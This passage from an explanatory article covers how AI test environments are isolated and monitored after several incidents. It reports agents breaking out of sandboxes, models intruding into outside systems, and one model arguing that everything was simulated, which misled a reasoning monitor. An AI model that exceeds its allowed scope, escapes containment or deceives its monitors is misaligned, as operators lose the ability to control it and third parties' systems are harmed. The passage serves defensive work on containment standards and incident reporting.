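- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the connection is open by mistake, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
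- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes outside its scope.

Monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough by itself. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads what a model writes as it works, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. A rule that blocks unapproved network connections applies regardless of what the model argues.

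OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face breach included tighter network controls, more security testing and monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to its technical report (2026). For outside evaluators, it promised in August to review its approval process for internet access and lowered safeguards, and to set expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. This commitment to write requirements was less specific than the requirements Anthropic published.

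Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it without a new process for containing them. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the company had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Irregular also promised a white paper on safe testing but gave no date for it. Because Irregular's post about the incidents gave no dates for its fixes and no way to verify them, an expert quoted by The Record complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

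AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC.

### Less outside testing, or better outside testing?

The incidents support an argument for restricting outside tests. Every evaluator that receives a model without safeguards adds a place where the isolation can fail, and the developer can't fully inspect that place. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to test a model, which left little time to find mistakes. A developer could keep such models in its own buildings, or let outsiders see only the results.

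But the Hugging Face breach happened inside OpenAI, and it involved far more agents than any of the other incidents. Moving tests in-house would also make it harder to learn about problems like the one AISI found in Astra. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR instead called for independent investigators to have deeper access, including to the training that might have caused the misbehaviour. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week METR investigation that can be extended, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

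Test conditions can be restricted without restricting who runs the tests. In October, an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked organisations to disconnect models with cyberattack abilities from the internet by default. It also called for an international body to set containment standards and for organisations to record and publish their failures. AISI's agents needed the internet for tools, but an evaluator could often copy the tools into the sandbox beforehand. Tests that depend on live websites would lose some realism offline, and testers would have to justify each exception to the default.

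### Standards for isolating tests

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing advanced AI, which they call "super intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend that AI agents be able to reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Operators should also attack their own controls before relying on them, bring in independent auditors, and start or restart a test only if senior leaders accept the risk.

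The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. This would cover Anthropic's cases, even though its prompts never stated which systems were off limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) notes that the agencies also cover near-misses and tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit flaws in their controls.

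A list of approved addresses would probably have prevented the Irregular and AISI cases. It might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke through the isolation, so the advice to use several layers of protection matters more there. Australia's government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

The US practices ask organisations to voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible "where appropriate". Google had told the affected companies and federal authorities about Gemini's intrusions but had not disclosed them publicly, partly because the model had stopped. Google could still make the same choice under the new practices.
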